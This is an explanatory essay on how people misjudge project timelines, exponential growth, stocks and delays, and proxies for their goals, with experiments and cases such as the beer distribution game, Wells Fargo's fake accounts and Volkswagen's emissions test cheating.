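If shops like the baker's take an average of 20 weeks to fit out and she expects hers to take 10, she should plan for 14 weeks when the correlation (r) between guesses like hers and the actual times is 0.6. If there were no correlation, she should ignore her guess and plan for 20.

Governments use a version of this method that sets aside a reserve. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, for transport projects. Suppose that half of all comparable tunnels overran by no more than 10 per cent, and four fifths by no more than 40 per cent. A government that accepts an even chance of overspending would add 10 per cent to the engineers' figure, and one that accepts only a one-in-five chance would add 40 per cent. A project can need this reserve even when its central estimate is accurate. The British report *Updating the evidence behind the optimism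 bias uplifts for transport appraisals* says that older methods often estimated the median or most likely outcome accurately, yet projects that relied on them had large overruns.

The method seems to work reasonably well. *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* compared it with the usual techniques on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that Britain, which used the method, beat its target for the probability of finishing projects within budget by 12 per cent, while the United States, which did not use it, fell 17 per cent short. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

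Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, argues that reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the results of similar past projects, is inaccurate for very large public projects. There is good reason to expect this, because few projects of that size resemble one another. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of costs, since the planners of projects as different as a dam and a computer system may be similarly optimistic. But planners can also exaggerate how unusual their project is. Budzier found that the strongest warning of a runaway budget was people on the project saying that it was unique.

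### Putting off what one has planned

An accurate forecast is of little use to someone who does not carry out the plan. Economists usually model this second fault by giving extra weight to whatever happens now. If u₀ is the benefit a person gets today (negative if it is a cost), u₁ tomorrow's and so on, she values a course of action at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience. It reduces the value of each later day slightly more than that of the day before, and over a few days it is very close to 1. The factor β reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion. A person with β below 1 has present bias, and will reverse some of her plans when the time comes.

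Suppose a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 faces a task that takes 10 units of effort and brings a reward worth 12 units a day later. Today, she values doing it tomorrow at 0.7 × (−10 + 12) = 1.4, so she plans to do it. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts in full but the reward is still discounted, so the task is worth −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6. She puts it off, although she has learned nothing new. With this bias, the reward would have to be worth more than about 14.3 units for her to do the task on the day.

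Most people appear to be much less biased than this. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles. In the experiments, people divided money or work between an earlier date and a later one, and the average β was between 0.95 and 0.97. The bias was stronger for work than for money, but the difference was less clear after correcting for researchers' tendency to publish striking results. With β at 0.95, a task with an immediate burden of 10 needs a later benefit of only a little over 10.5, and the woman in the example would do hers on time.

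A small bias can add up to a large loss if it applies afresh every day. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort once and then saves someone 0.3 units a day for years. With β at 0.95, the effort feels like only 9.5 if she leaves it until tomorrow, and the day's saving she loses by waiting feels like less than 0.3. So she waits, and the next day she faces the same choice. After 100 days she has lost 30 units, three times the effort of the chore. This happens only if she believes each evening, too optimistically, that she will do it tomorrow.

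The two faults are therefore hard to separate. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) counts missed deadlines and last-minute work as part of the planning fallacy, and a student who thinks an essay takes two days has no reason to begin ten days early. One way to tell which fault is at work is to give people a realistic forecast and see whether they change their behaviour. In Buehler and colleagues' computer assignment they did not, which suggests that bad forecasts did not cause the delay. But the assignment took an hour, so they had little reason to start early anyway.

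### From intention to action

People also fail to act for reasons unrelated to β. They forget, miss the right moment or get caught up in something else. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimated that people carry out about half of their intentions. Persuading people that something is worth doing is also a fairly weak way of getting it done. The same two psychologists had earlier pooled 47 experiments that succeeded in strengthening people's intentions, and found that intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation on average while behaviour changed by only 0.36.

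An if-then plan, such as "when I have locked up on Tuesday, I will ring the electrician", helps by settling in advance when to act. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average improvement of 0.65 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person ahead of about three quarters of those without such a plan. The benefit can be much smaller outside the laboratory. When Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) prompted employees of an American company to write down the date and time of their flu vaccination, about 37 per cent had it, against 33 per cent of those who received only a reminder of the clinic's times. That is a useful gain from adding one line to a letter, although most of the employees still did not get vaccinated.

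Deadlines have a stronger effect. Buehler and colleagues asked 62 students about schoolwork that was due in 12.9 days on average. The students expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0. Most missed their own target, but 81 per cent met the deadline. A later deadline also delays the work. Students given two weeks for the one-hour computer assignment finished it after 9.1 days on average, while those given one week finished after 4.3. If a manager allows more time for a project because earlier ones ran late, the work may start later. She would do better to keep the extra time in reserve and set earlier deadlines for the stages.

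### Late defences and lapsed commitments

The planning fallacy gives an opponent more time than the planners expect. Suppose the shopkeepers of a small town hear that a supermarket chain is coming, and plan a joint delivery service to keep their customers. They expect it to take six months, but if they are as optimistic as the thesis students, it will take nearly ten. The chain could open in five months by paying its builders overtime, but if it knows that such schemes usually run late, it can save that money and open in eight months, still before the delivery service starts.

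An opponent may well know that a group is likely to finish later than it expects. Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting when someone else would finish made more use of that person's record and, if anything, expected too much delay. The tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take is regular enough to exploit, and is easier to see from outside. But a fair number of groups finish on time, and an opponent who counts too confidently on a delay can still lose to one of them.

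Without the fallacy, the shopkeepers would know in the first month that their service was going to be late, while they could still hire more help or settle for something simpler, such as taking orders by telephone. An accurate forecast alone would not speed up the work, so if they had no such alternative, they would only learn earlier that they were going to lose. Knowing the chain's opening date would also help them, because people work to deadlines. The chain therefore has a reason to keep the date secret.

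An opponent can also make a project take longer than expected. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, he expected to win within about a month and took food for roughly that long. The Russian armies retreated, the campaign lasted five months, and most of his men did not return. A better forecast might have stopped him from invading. But Russia's size and climate did much of the damage, and would have done the same to an army with a realistic timetable.

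An opponent can gain by delaying people who often fail to follow through. Suppose an insurer owes a woman €1,000 for storm damage, payable in a month, and offers her a smaller sum today. She would take anything over €700 if her β were 0.7, but at 0.95, the average that Imai and colleagues found, the insurer has to offer more than €950, so present bias saves it at most €50. It can save more by asking for another form. She intends to send it, but if even one claimant in five never does, the insurer saves an average of €200 per claim. She can protect herself by handing the claim to a solicitor while she feels determined, so that it no longer depends on her following through.

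The same applies to larger commitments, such as a boycott, a strike or a threat of sanctions. An opponent can wait out a commitment much more easily if people must renew it every week than if it continues until somebody cancels it. Waiting can also succeed for reasons unrelated to psychology, as when strikers give in because they can no longer pay the rent. Present bias explains their giving in only if they could afford to hold out, had good reason to, and accepted an offer they had voted to refuse a few days earlier.

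## Misreading growth, accumulation and delay

Planners who estimate their own work correctly can still be too late if they misjudge how fast a threat is growing. People often misjudge systems with feedback, in which the present state affects what happens next. For example, infected people infect others, and empty shelves lead a shopkeeper to place orders that fill them weeks later. Most people expect a steady cause to have a steady and immediate effect. With feedback, the effect may accelerate, accumulate, or arrive after people have stopped waiting for it, so they can misjudge it even when they have all the facts.

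### Growth

If 1,000 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days, it doubles five times in fifteen days and reaches 1,000 × 2⁵ = 32,000. A person who extends the curve as a straight line sees 1,000 new cases in the first three days, adds 1,000 for every three days after that, and expects 6,000. She also expects the total to take 45 days to reach 16,000, when it takes 12. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

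In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one figure for each year. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the series reaches about 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the answers in a formula. When a series really grows by a factor g each year, people continue it roughly as if the factor were

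g^β

with β typically below 0.2. Even at 0.2, they would multiply by only 1.22 a year and reach about 400.

Extra data did not help. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students either three, five or seven points from the same curves, and those who saw seven gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. Small steps between the figures seem to make growth look gentler. (The students had only 20 seconds for each question.)

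The coronavirus pandemic let researchers test the bias on something people cared about. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 how many cases their country had had on each of the previous five days. The answers were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so understated the growth by 46 per cent. People who had not followed the news might also have given answers that rose too slowly, so this result alone does not show that they misunderstood growth. In another experiment, the researchers told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some participants estimated the total after 15 days directly, while others worked towards it in three-day steps. Those who worked in steps gave estimates 2.7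 times as high on average and were more willing to support social distancing.

People also underestimate how much they gain by slowing growth. If measures raise the doubling time in the first example from three days to five, there will be 8,000 cases after 15 days instead of 32,000, so the measures prevent 24,000. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants forecast the number of cases in an epidemic with and without such measures, and estimated how many cases the measures would prevent. Among those who estimated the prevented cases before making their forecasts, between two thirds and three quarters gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

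Better presentation reduces the bias. *Intuition and exponential growth*, an experiment with 227 students in Zurich, found much less of it when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of its daily percentage. A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the number by the same amount, also helps because it shows steady exponential growth as a straight line, which people extend accurately. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found this with 521 people, and also that mathematical knowledge helped. Inverting the figures is another remedy. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people extend a falling series, such as the number of residents for each infected person, considerably better than a rising one, although only about a quarter of participants got the numerical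 versions right.

Langer and two co-authors found that a calculator can correct arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how growth works. Their participants also greatly overrated their own intuition, and people who trust their guesses have little reason to check them.

Fast growth rarely lasts, so some caution in projecting it is sensible. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a firm's growth slows as it runs out of new customers. The early research also has critics. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls one seminal and still much-cited study "seriously flawed". But the bias has appeared in many later experiments with different methods, including some where participants knew the growth would continue, so the evidence for it does not depend on any single study.

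### Accumulation

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bath, and a flow is what fills or drains it. The rule that connects them is simple:

stock at the end = stock at the start + total inflow − total outflow

In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and the management scholar John Sterman showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bath, with graphs of the water running in and out, and asked them to sketch the water level. Fewer than half got it right. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, then tried to find out why. One of their problems gives the number of people entering and leaving a department store:

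| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

Seventy-eight graduate students at MIT saw a table showing how many people entered and left a store each minute, and were asked when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. More people entered than left until minute 6, the numbers were equal in minute 7, and after that more left than entered, so the store was fullest around minute 7. It gained 12 people before then and lost 24 afterwards, so it was emptiest at the end. Of the students, 54 per cent answered the first question correctly and 45 per cent the second.

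A longer version, drawn as a graph, was harder. Among 173 graduate students from MIT and Harvard, all of whom had studied calculus, about 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and left, but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. The store is filling fastest then, but it keeps filling for some time afterwards. When another 282 students drew a graph of the number of people in the store, 46 per cent got it wrong, and most of them copied the shape of a flow.

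Neither familiar settings, such as baths and cars, nor a strong incentive noticeably improved the answers. In one experiment, students could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly instead of staying for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent identified the minute when the total was highest. They were told only which answers were wrong, and those who eventually solved both problems needed 4.6 attempts on average. In another experiment, a store started empty, and each minute 10 people entered and 5 left. Nearly half of 37 undergraduates failed to give the correct number of people inside after each minute, and most of those who failed answered 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

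*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that graphs and coordinate systems may hide what people understand, much as the wording of a probability puzzle can. Students did no better with the table or a version in plain sentences, which is evidence that graphs aren't the whole problem. People can fill a bath without overflowing it because they can watch the water rise and turn off the tap, whereas a person reading yearly figures has to work out the level. Sterman later found that students did better on such problems after a course in system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback.

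The error matters for climate policy. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so a modest cut in emissions would have slowed the build-up without stopping it. But in experiments the researchers cite, most adults expected the amount in the atmosphere to fall along with emissions.

### Delay

A delay can turn a small disturbance into a large one. The best-known demonstration is the beer distribution game, which Sterman (1989) used in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* to study how people manage stocks. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive deliveries, fill as many orders as they can, and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to produce. New beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier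 has run out. Each week, every case in storage costs $0.50 and every case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Each player begins with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ends.

The retailer's stock falls, so he orders more, but nothing extra arrives the next week. If he is 12 cases short and places three weekly orders of 12 before the first delivery comes, he will have ordered 36 cases to fill a gap of 12. His supplier sees a surge, runs short as well, and orders even more. In Sterman's 1987 draft, which describes 11 teams, customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the retailers' orders peaked at 15 on average, the wholesalers' at 19, the distributors' at 27 and the factories' at 32.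 When the beer arrived, everyone had too much and orders collapsed.

Sterman found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + a(T − S − bL)

Here S is the player's stock, less any beer he owes, T is a target, and L is the beer he has ordered but not yet received. The number a is the fraction of a shortage he tries to correct each week, and b is the fraction of the beer on its way that he takes into account. A player with b = 0 forgets each order until it arrives. The average value of b was 0.34. One factory manager ignored the beer on its way and ordered about two thirds of the shortage every week. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and he later had 69 cases in stock when his customer wanted about five a week.

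The teams' costs averaged $2,028. With the best settings Sterman could find by simulation, the same rule would have cost $204. The true minimum may be lower, because the game is too complicated to solve exactly. But he chose those settings knowing what customers would do, so even a careful beginner would probably have spent more than $204. If the players had applied their own rules consistently from week to week, they would have saved only about 5 per cent. Software helps a great deal here if it keeps count of the orders on their way, but very little if it copies the manager's habits.

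Most players blamed the customers for the swings. When asked afterwards to draw customer demand, they usually drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe how steady it had been. Players who acted on this belief would have tried to forecast demand better, although the main fault lay in how they ordered. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, showed that the swings persist even when all the players know the pattern of demand in advance. Letting players see one another's stocks reduced the swings somewhat but did not remove them.

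### Simulated towns and regions

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied people who faced growth, accumulation and delay together. In *The Logic of Failure* (1989), he describes Tanaland, a computer simulation of an African region of farmers and herders. Twelve participants had complete power over it for ten simulated years. Many improved medical care and the food supply, and at first things went well. The population then grew faster than the food supply, and famine followed. The participants had the information to foresee this, but they were busy with the problems they had already noticed.

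In another simulation, 48 people each governed a small town called Lohhausen, whose main employer was a watch factory. The good mayors made more decisions, asked why things happened as well as what was happening, checked their assumptions, and followed problems through. The poor ones jumped from one subject to another or retreated into a small matter they could manage. It is hard to tell how much this behaviour caused their failure, since a mayor whose town is going bankrupt has more emergencies to deal with. Intelligence test scores did not predict success in Lohhausen, although later researchers found a connection in simulations with clearer goals.

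Dörner also found that teaching people how to handle complex systems could convince them that they had learned something useful without improving their performance. Experience seems to help more. In a related simulation, business executives did better than students, perhaps because they were used to balancing several aims at once.

### Meeting a rival too late

A rival that grows exponentially can exploit people who expect it to grow in a straight line. Suppose it has one sixteenth of a country's strength and doubles that every year, so it will draw level in four years. Each year the country assumes that the rival will keep adding as much as it added in the past year. After two years the rival has a quarter of the country's strength, having added an eighth in the past year, so the country expects to stay ahead for another six years. A year later the rival has half and has just added a quarter,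 so the country expects to stay ahead for only two more years. If the country starts building defences at that point and they take three years, it will finish them two years after the rival has drawn level.

With a correct forecast, the country could have started after the first year and finished just in time. But if the defences took five years to build, the country would have finished too late even with a correct forecast at the outset. The shopkeepers were in a similar position because they had no quicker alternative to their delivery service.

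Governments employ people who can calculate, so they do not have to rely on intuition. In early 2020, Britain's scientific advisers knew that an epidemic grows exponentially, but they put the doubling time at five or six days when it was three or four. This was partly because they had too few tests and the figures came late, problems that better intuition about growth would not have solved. In the earlier example, a doubling time of five days instead of three gives a quarter as many cases after 15 days. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later told members of parliament that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the number of deaths in the first wave.

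Politicians and voters may still underestimate exponential growth, and they can delay a response that experts recommend. Lammers and colleagues note that known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 in March 2020, while the presidents of the United States and Brazil played down the danger and about one American in four opposed social distancing. Their reasons surely included the cost of closing businesses as well as exponential growth bias. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its people presumably find exponential growth no more intuitive than anyone else does, but its officials remembered the 2003 SARS epidemic and had plans ready.

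Institutions can correct the other two errors by keeping suitable records. If a rival builds 100 missiles one year, 80 the next and 60 the year after, a newspaper reader may think it is disarming, but an analyst who counts the missiles will see 240 more than before. Firms likewise keep lists of what they have ordered, and Sterman does not believe real managers forget their own orders. He thinks the error returns across a whole industry, because each firm knows only its own plans and many may be building to fill the same shortage. Allies who arm separately against a common threat could make the same mistake unless they share their plans.

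A rival also cannot count on people to underestimate it. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but by the autumn of 1961 it had only a handful. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have, and the United States responded by building far more of its own.

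## Choosing means that do not serve the goal

People can forecast a project well and carry it out as planned but still not get what they wanted, because the project was a poor way of getting it. Matching means to a goal takes four steps: stating the goal, listing ways to reach it, checking that the chosen way serves it, and stopping if it does not. Experiments have found regular errors in the first three steps. The evidence that people fail to stop because of "sunk costs" is weaker than the fame of the idea suggests.

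### Why people are not strategic by default

Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, discusses a man who wants above all to become a great comedian and tries to do so by watching old episodes of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. She lists things that people in his position don't do without deliberate effort. They don't ask themselves what they are trying to achieve or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They feel little curiosity about what would help, and don't find out how other people managed it. They rarely test a range of methods, including unfamiliar ones, and then put most of their energy into those that work best. They also don't check that they really want the goal, or arrange their surroundings and company to keep themselves going when the work is discouraging.

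Salamon thinks people pursue their goals badly because most courses of action are ineffective, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong. An eight-year-old would fail a calculus test without any hidden wish to fail. Adults likewise need something to guide them to the few methods that work, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has done this strongly enough. People may also understand what would help and still not feel drawn to do it. Someone standing on the glass floor of a tall building can similarly know that she is safe and still be frightened.

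Salamon gives the example of people who type for hours a day with two fingers and never take a typing course. Suppose an office worker types for two hours a day, and 30 hours of practice would double her speed. She would then save an hour a day and recover the 30 hours in six working weeks, so it is hard to defend skipping the practice as a sensible way to save effort. But Salamon relies on examples like this one and presents her explanation as a guess. She doesn't show how often people fail at each step or how much they lose.

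### Goals that people forget to state

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that would matter to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then read a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and marked those they had already listed. The 62 who followed the instructions ticked 13.6 on average, but had listed only 6.0 of these. Nine in ten had listed their most important objective, but 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

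In a later study, 28 students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think about what they wanted from it, and could ask others for advice. They still failed to think of more than half of the objectives they later ticked on a list. Several days afterwards, they rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. Those they had thought of themselves scored 7.4 on average, and those they had missed scored 6.8. The researchers had also added an objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not simply approving anything that sounded sensible.

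Managers did no better at naming their own objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of a new software company, Seagate Software, for about an hour each about what it should achieve. Their combined list had 39 objectives, and they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them.

Bond and colleagues did not test whether people choose worse when they leave objectives out. A student who leaves "location" off her list may still notice when she visits the school that she would hate to live there. An omission probably does more harm when somebody else acts on the list, for example when a client gives an architect a written brief and then goes abroad.

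This weakness is easy to reduce. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of some general categories, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them they had missed important ones. Combining several people's lists also helps, as it did at Seagate. A group with time for a meeting can therefore remove much of this weakness, if it does not let a rival write the list.

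### Options that people overlook

A person who knows what she wants still has to think of ways to get it. The engineer Leidy Klotz was building a toy bridge with his young son when he saw that one tower was shorter than the other. While Klotz went to fetch a block for the short tower, his son took one off the tall tower.

Klotz and three colleagues then tested whether most people would do as he had. In one of the eight experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021), people could earn a dollar by making a Lego roof strong enough to hold a brick. The roof rested on a single small block at one corner. Each piece they added cost ten cents, so the cheapest solution was to remove the small block and let the roof lie flat on the wall below. Only 41 per cent did this, compared with 61 per cent when the instructions pointed out that removing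 pieces was free. In other experiments, people were more likely to overlook solutions that involved removing something when they had only one attempt or had something else to think about.

The researchers suggest that ideas for adding something come to mind more easily, and that people often accept the first idea that is good enough. The tendency to add probably has limits. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the study, points out that when people imagine how a past event could have gone differently, they are more likely to undo something they did than to add something they failed to do.

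A rival might use the habit to slow an organisation down. If a company answers every security scare with a new procedure and never removes an old one, someone who can easily cause scares can gradually fill its employees' days with paperwork. A rule that every new procedure must replace an old one would give some protection, because people would remember that they can remove procedures.

### Points, scores and overheads

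People often judge their progress by something easier to see than the goal. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) offered students a choice between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task, which also offered the more popular flavour. For another group, the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task, although the points had no other use.

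Points can also mislead people by making an uncertain reward look certain, because a person is sure to get the points but may not get the reward they are supposed to be exchanged for. They can hide diminishing returns too, when every hour of work earns the same number of points but each extra point is worth less than the last.

Managers can make a similar mistake with performance measures. A firm that wants satisfied customers surveys them, and its managers soon start working for high scores instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this error surrogation, which means treating a measure of a goal as if it were the goal. In two experiments, they found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on one measure of the goal than when it depended on several.

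A manager whose bonus depends on the score has a good reason to raise it, whether or not she has forgotten about the customers, so it is easier to tell whether she is making a mistake when she has nothing to gain from the score. An experiment described in *Surrogation* found that having a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay does not depend on it. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), 80 online workers played managers, and those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. It made no difference whether their imaginary company valued control or flexibility.

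Surrogation seems to be a way of saving effort. In a brain-imaging experiment, Black, Kirwan and colleagues found that people who took longer to respond and had more active brains surrogated less, but this does not prove that making people think longer would stop them from surrogating. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers surrogate less when they take part in choosing the strategy. According to Akinyele, just discussing the strategy may not be enough.

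Donors who don't check how effective a charity is can do far less good than they could have done. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, note that $100 can save a person from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, while training one guide dog costs $50,000, enough to protect 500 people from the disease. Experts think the best charities working on global poverty are about 100 times as effective as typical ones, whereas the public puts the figure at about 1.5. If the experts are right, a donor who picks a typical charity loses 99 per cent of the good she could have done, but if the public were right she would lose only a third and might reasonably not bother to look further.

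In a survey of 3,000 American donors, only 33 per cent said they had researched the charities they were considering, and 9 per cent said they had given on evidence of relative effectiveness. Many donors look at overheads, the share of its income that a charity spends on administration. Overheads are easy to compare but are a poor guide to results, since good staff and honest evaluation cost money. Caviola and colleagues add that judging charities by overheads encourages them to cut administrative costs even when doing so makes them less effective.

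### Carrying on too long

Once a plan is going badly, only the future should count. It makes sense to continue if

remaining benefit > remaining cost

Sunk costs are money and effort that have already been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of its sunk costs.

Finishing a bad project is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a tunnel costs €100 million and is worth only €70 million. The government should not have started it, but if it has already spent €60 million, it should finish the job, because another €40 million will buy something worth €70 million. A contractor who bids low and relies on the government to keep paying may therefore be exploiting sound reasoning. Even a government that was not prone to escalation would need a realistic estimate at the start to stop him.

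The evidence that sunk costs distort decisions is mixed. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15, but gave some buyers, chosen at random, an unexpected discount. Buyers who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, while those who got a discount attended 3.3. The difference mostly disappeared in the second half of the season.

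Later field experiments looked for the same pattern and did not find it. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro found that Zambian households that had paid more for a water disinfectant were no more likely to use it. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found that pregnant women in Kenya used free mosquito nets as readily as nets they had paid for. The effect appears more reliably when people answer questions about imaginary cases. In 2014, 36 laboratories asked more than 6,000 people how likely they would be to go to a football game in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket said they were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

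Research on escalation has had similar trouble. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to invest a company's research money. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million, while the other groups gave about $9 million. But in 1993 Scott Armstrong and two colleagues made seven such comparisons with 365 people and found little sign of escalation.

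Past spending can even discourage people from contributing. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated earlier experiments with 1,403 Americans. The participants preferred charities with lower past costs, although money already spent does not change what the next donation will buy. An opponent who tries to trap people by getting them to invest early therefore cannot be sure whether they will continue or withdraw.

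### Copying others and wanting several things

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives a reason to doubt that people should always follow Salamon's advice. It describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough cyanide to do serious harm over many years. A woman who tested which steps she could skip would probably conclude that most were useless, and would slowly poison her family. She does better to copy the whole procedure without understanding it.

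Copying is a good policy when earlier generations have faced the same problem and dropped the methods that failed. It is less useful to donors, who seldom learn what their gifts achieved, and even less useful against a new kind of rival that people have not had time to develop traditions for dealing with. People also copy when it hurts them. *The Marvelous Machiavellian Mind Reader* describes experiments with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player sometimes glimpses the other's coin a split second before showing his own. This helps the player who wants a match, but the player who wants a difference loses more often because he sometimes copies the coin involuntarily.

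An apparent mistake may also serve a goal the person has not mentioned. The would-be comedian may simply like cartoons. Many people regard giving as a matter of personal preference, according to Caviola and colleagues, and others think better of a donor who gives out of sympathy than of one who calculates. A man who supports a guide-dog charity in memory of his blind father may be getting exactly what he wants. The students choosing business schools had about twice as many objectives as they wrote down, so an observer who judged them by their lists would have mistaken some sensible choices for errors.

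One can test this defence by telling people about a better method and seeing whether they switch. Many donors switch when they learn that low overheads do not make a charity effective, so they had been making a mistake by their own standards. But when the charities serve different causes, people tend to stay with the one that appeals to them even after hearing that another does more good. Without such a test, the defence could justify any behaviour, since one can always invent a hidden goal that the behaviour serves.

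### Wells Fargo's accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with its customers, because people who use several of a bank's services tend to bring in more profit and are less likely to leave. It measured these relationships by counting accounts per customer, and pressed its staff to sell more accounts. Employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent, according to an article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler in the NZ Herald. The count was a fair measure of loyalty when customers opened accounts because they trusted the bank, but it became a very poor one once staff opened accounts to raise it. The fake accounts earned almost nothing, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

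Harris and Tayler blame measurement, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* blames the target and the leaders who set it and attached rewards and threats to it. The second view seems right about the branch staff, who knew that a fake account was no use to anyone but had to meet their quotas. Experimental evidence also supports it. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon paid people to make words out of jumbled letters and let them report their own results. People with a target to reach claimed more words they had not made than people who earned a fixed sum per word or competed for a prize, although all three groups produced about the same amount. Surrogation is a better explanation for any senior managers who saw the count rise and believed that customers were becoming more loyal.

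Public agencies have had the same problem. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) recalls Christopher Hood's account of Britain under Tony Blair, when individual public servants could face consequences for missing a target. English emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient, and some left people waiting in ambulances outside until they could be sure of meeting the limit. Long waits still became much rarer in those years, so a target can do some good even when people game it.

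### Supplying good readings

Wells Fargo published its count of accounts per household, and investors took it as evidence that the bank's strategy was working. Anyone who knows which measure people watch can try to make it look good while the goal suffers.

Suppose a town pays a contractor €120 for every pothole he fills, and judges him by how many he fills. A lasting repair costs him €100, and a patch that breaks up over the winter costs €40. He makes €20 on the repair and €80 on the patch, and patching also raises his count because he can fill the same hole again next year. The town could discover this at very little cost by counting the open holes each spring. By the counterfactual test, most of its loss comes from surrogation, because it would have checked the roads with the same resources if it had kept its goal clearly in mind.

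In other cases people remember the goal but find it expensive to measure. American regulators judged diesel cars by a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some of its cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulators knew they wanted clean air, not good test results, but they had few measurements from real driving until researchers at West Virginia University published some in 2014. Avoiding surrogation would have helped them much less than it would help the town.

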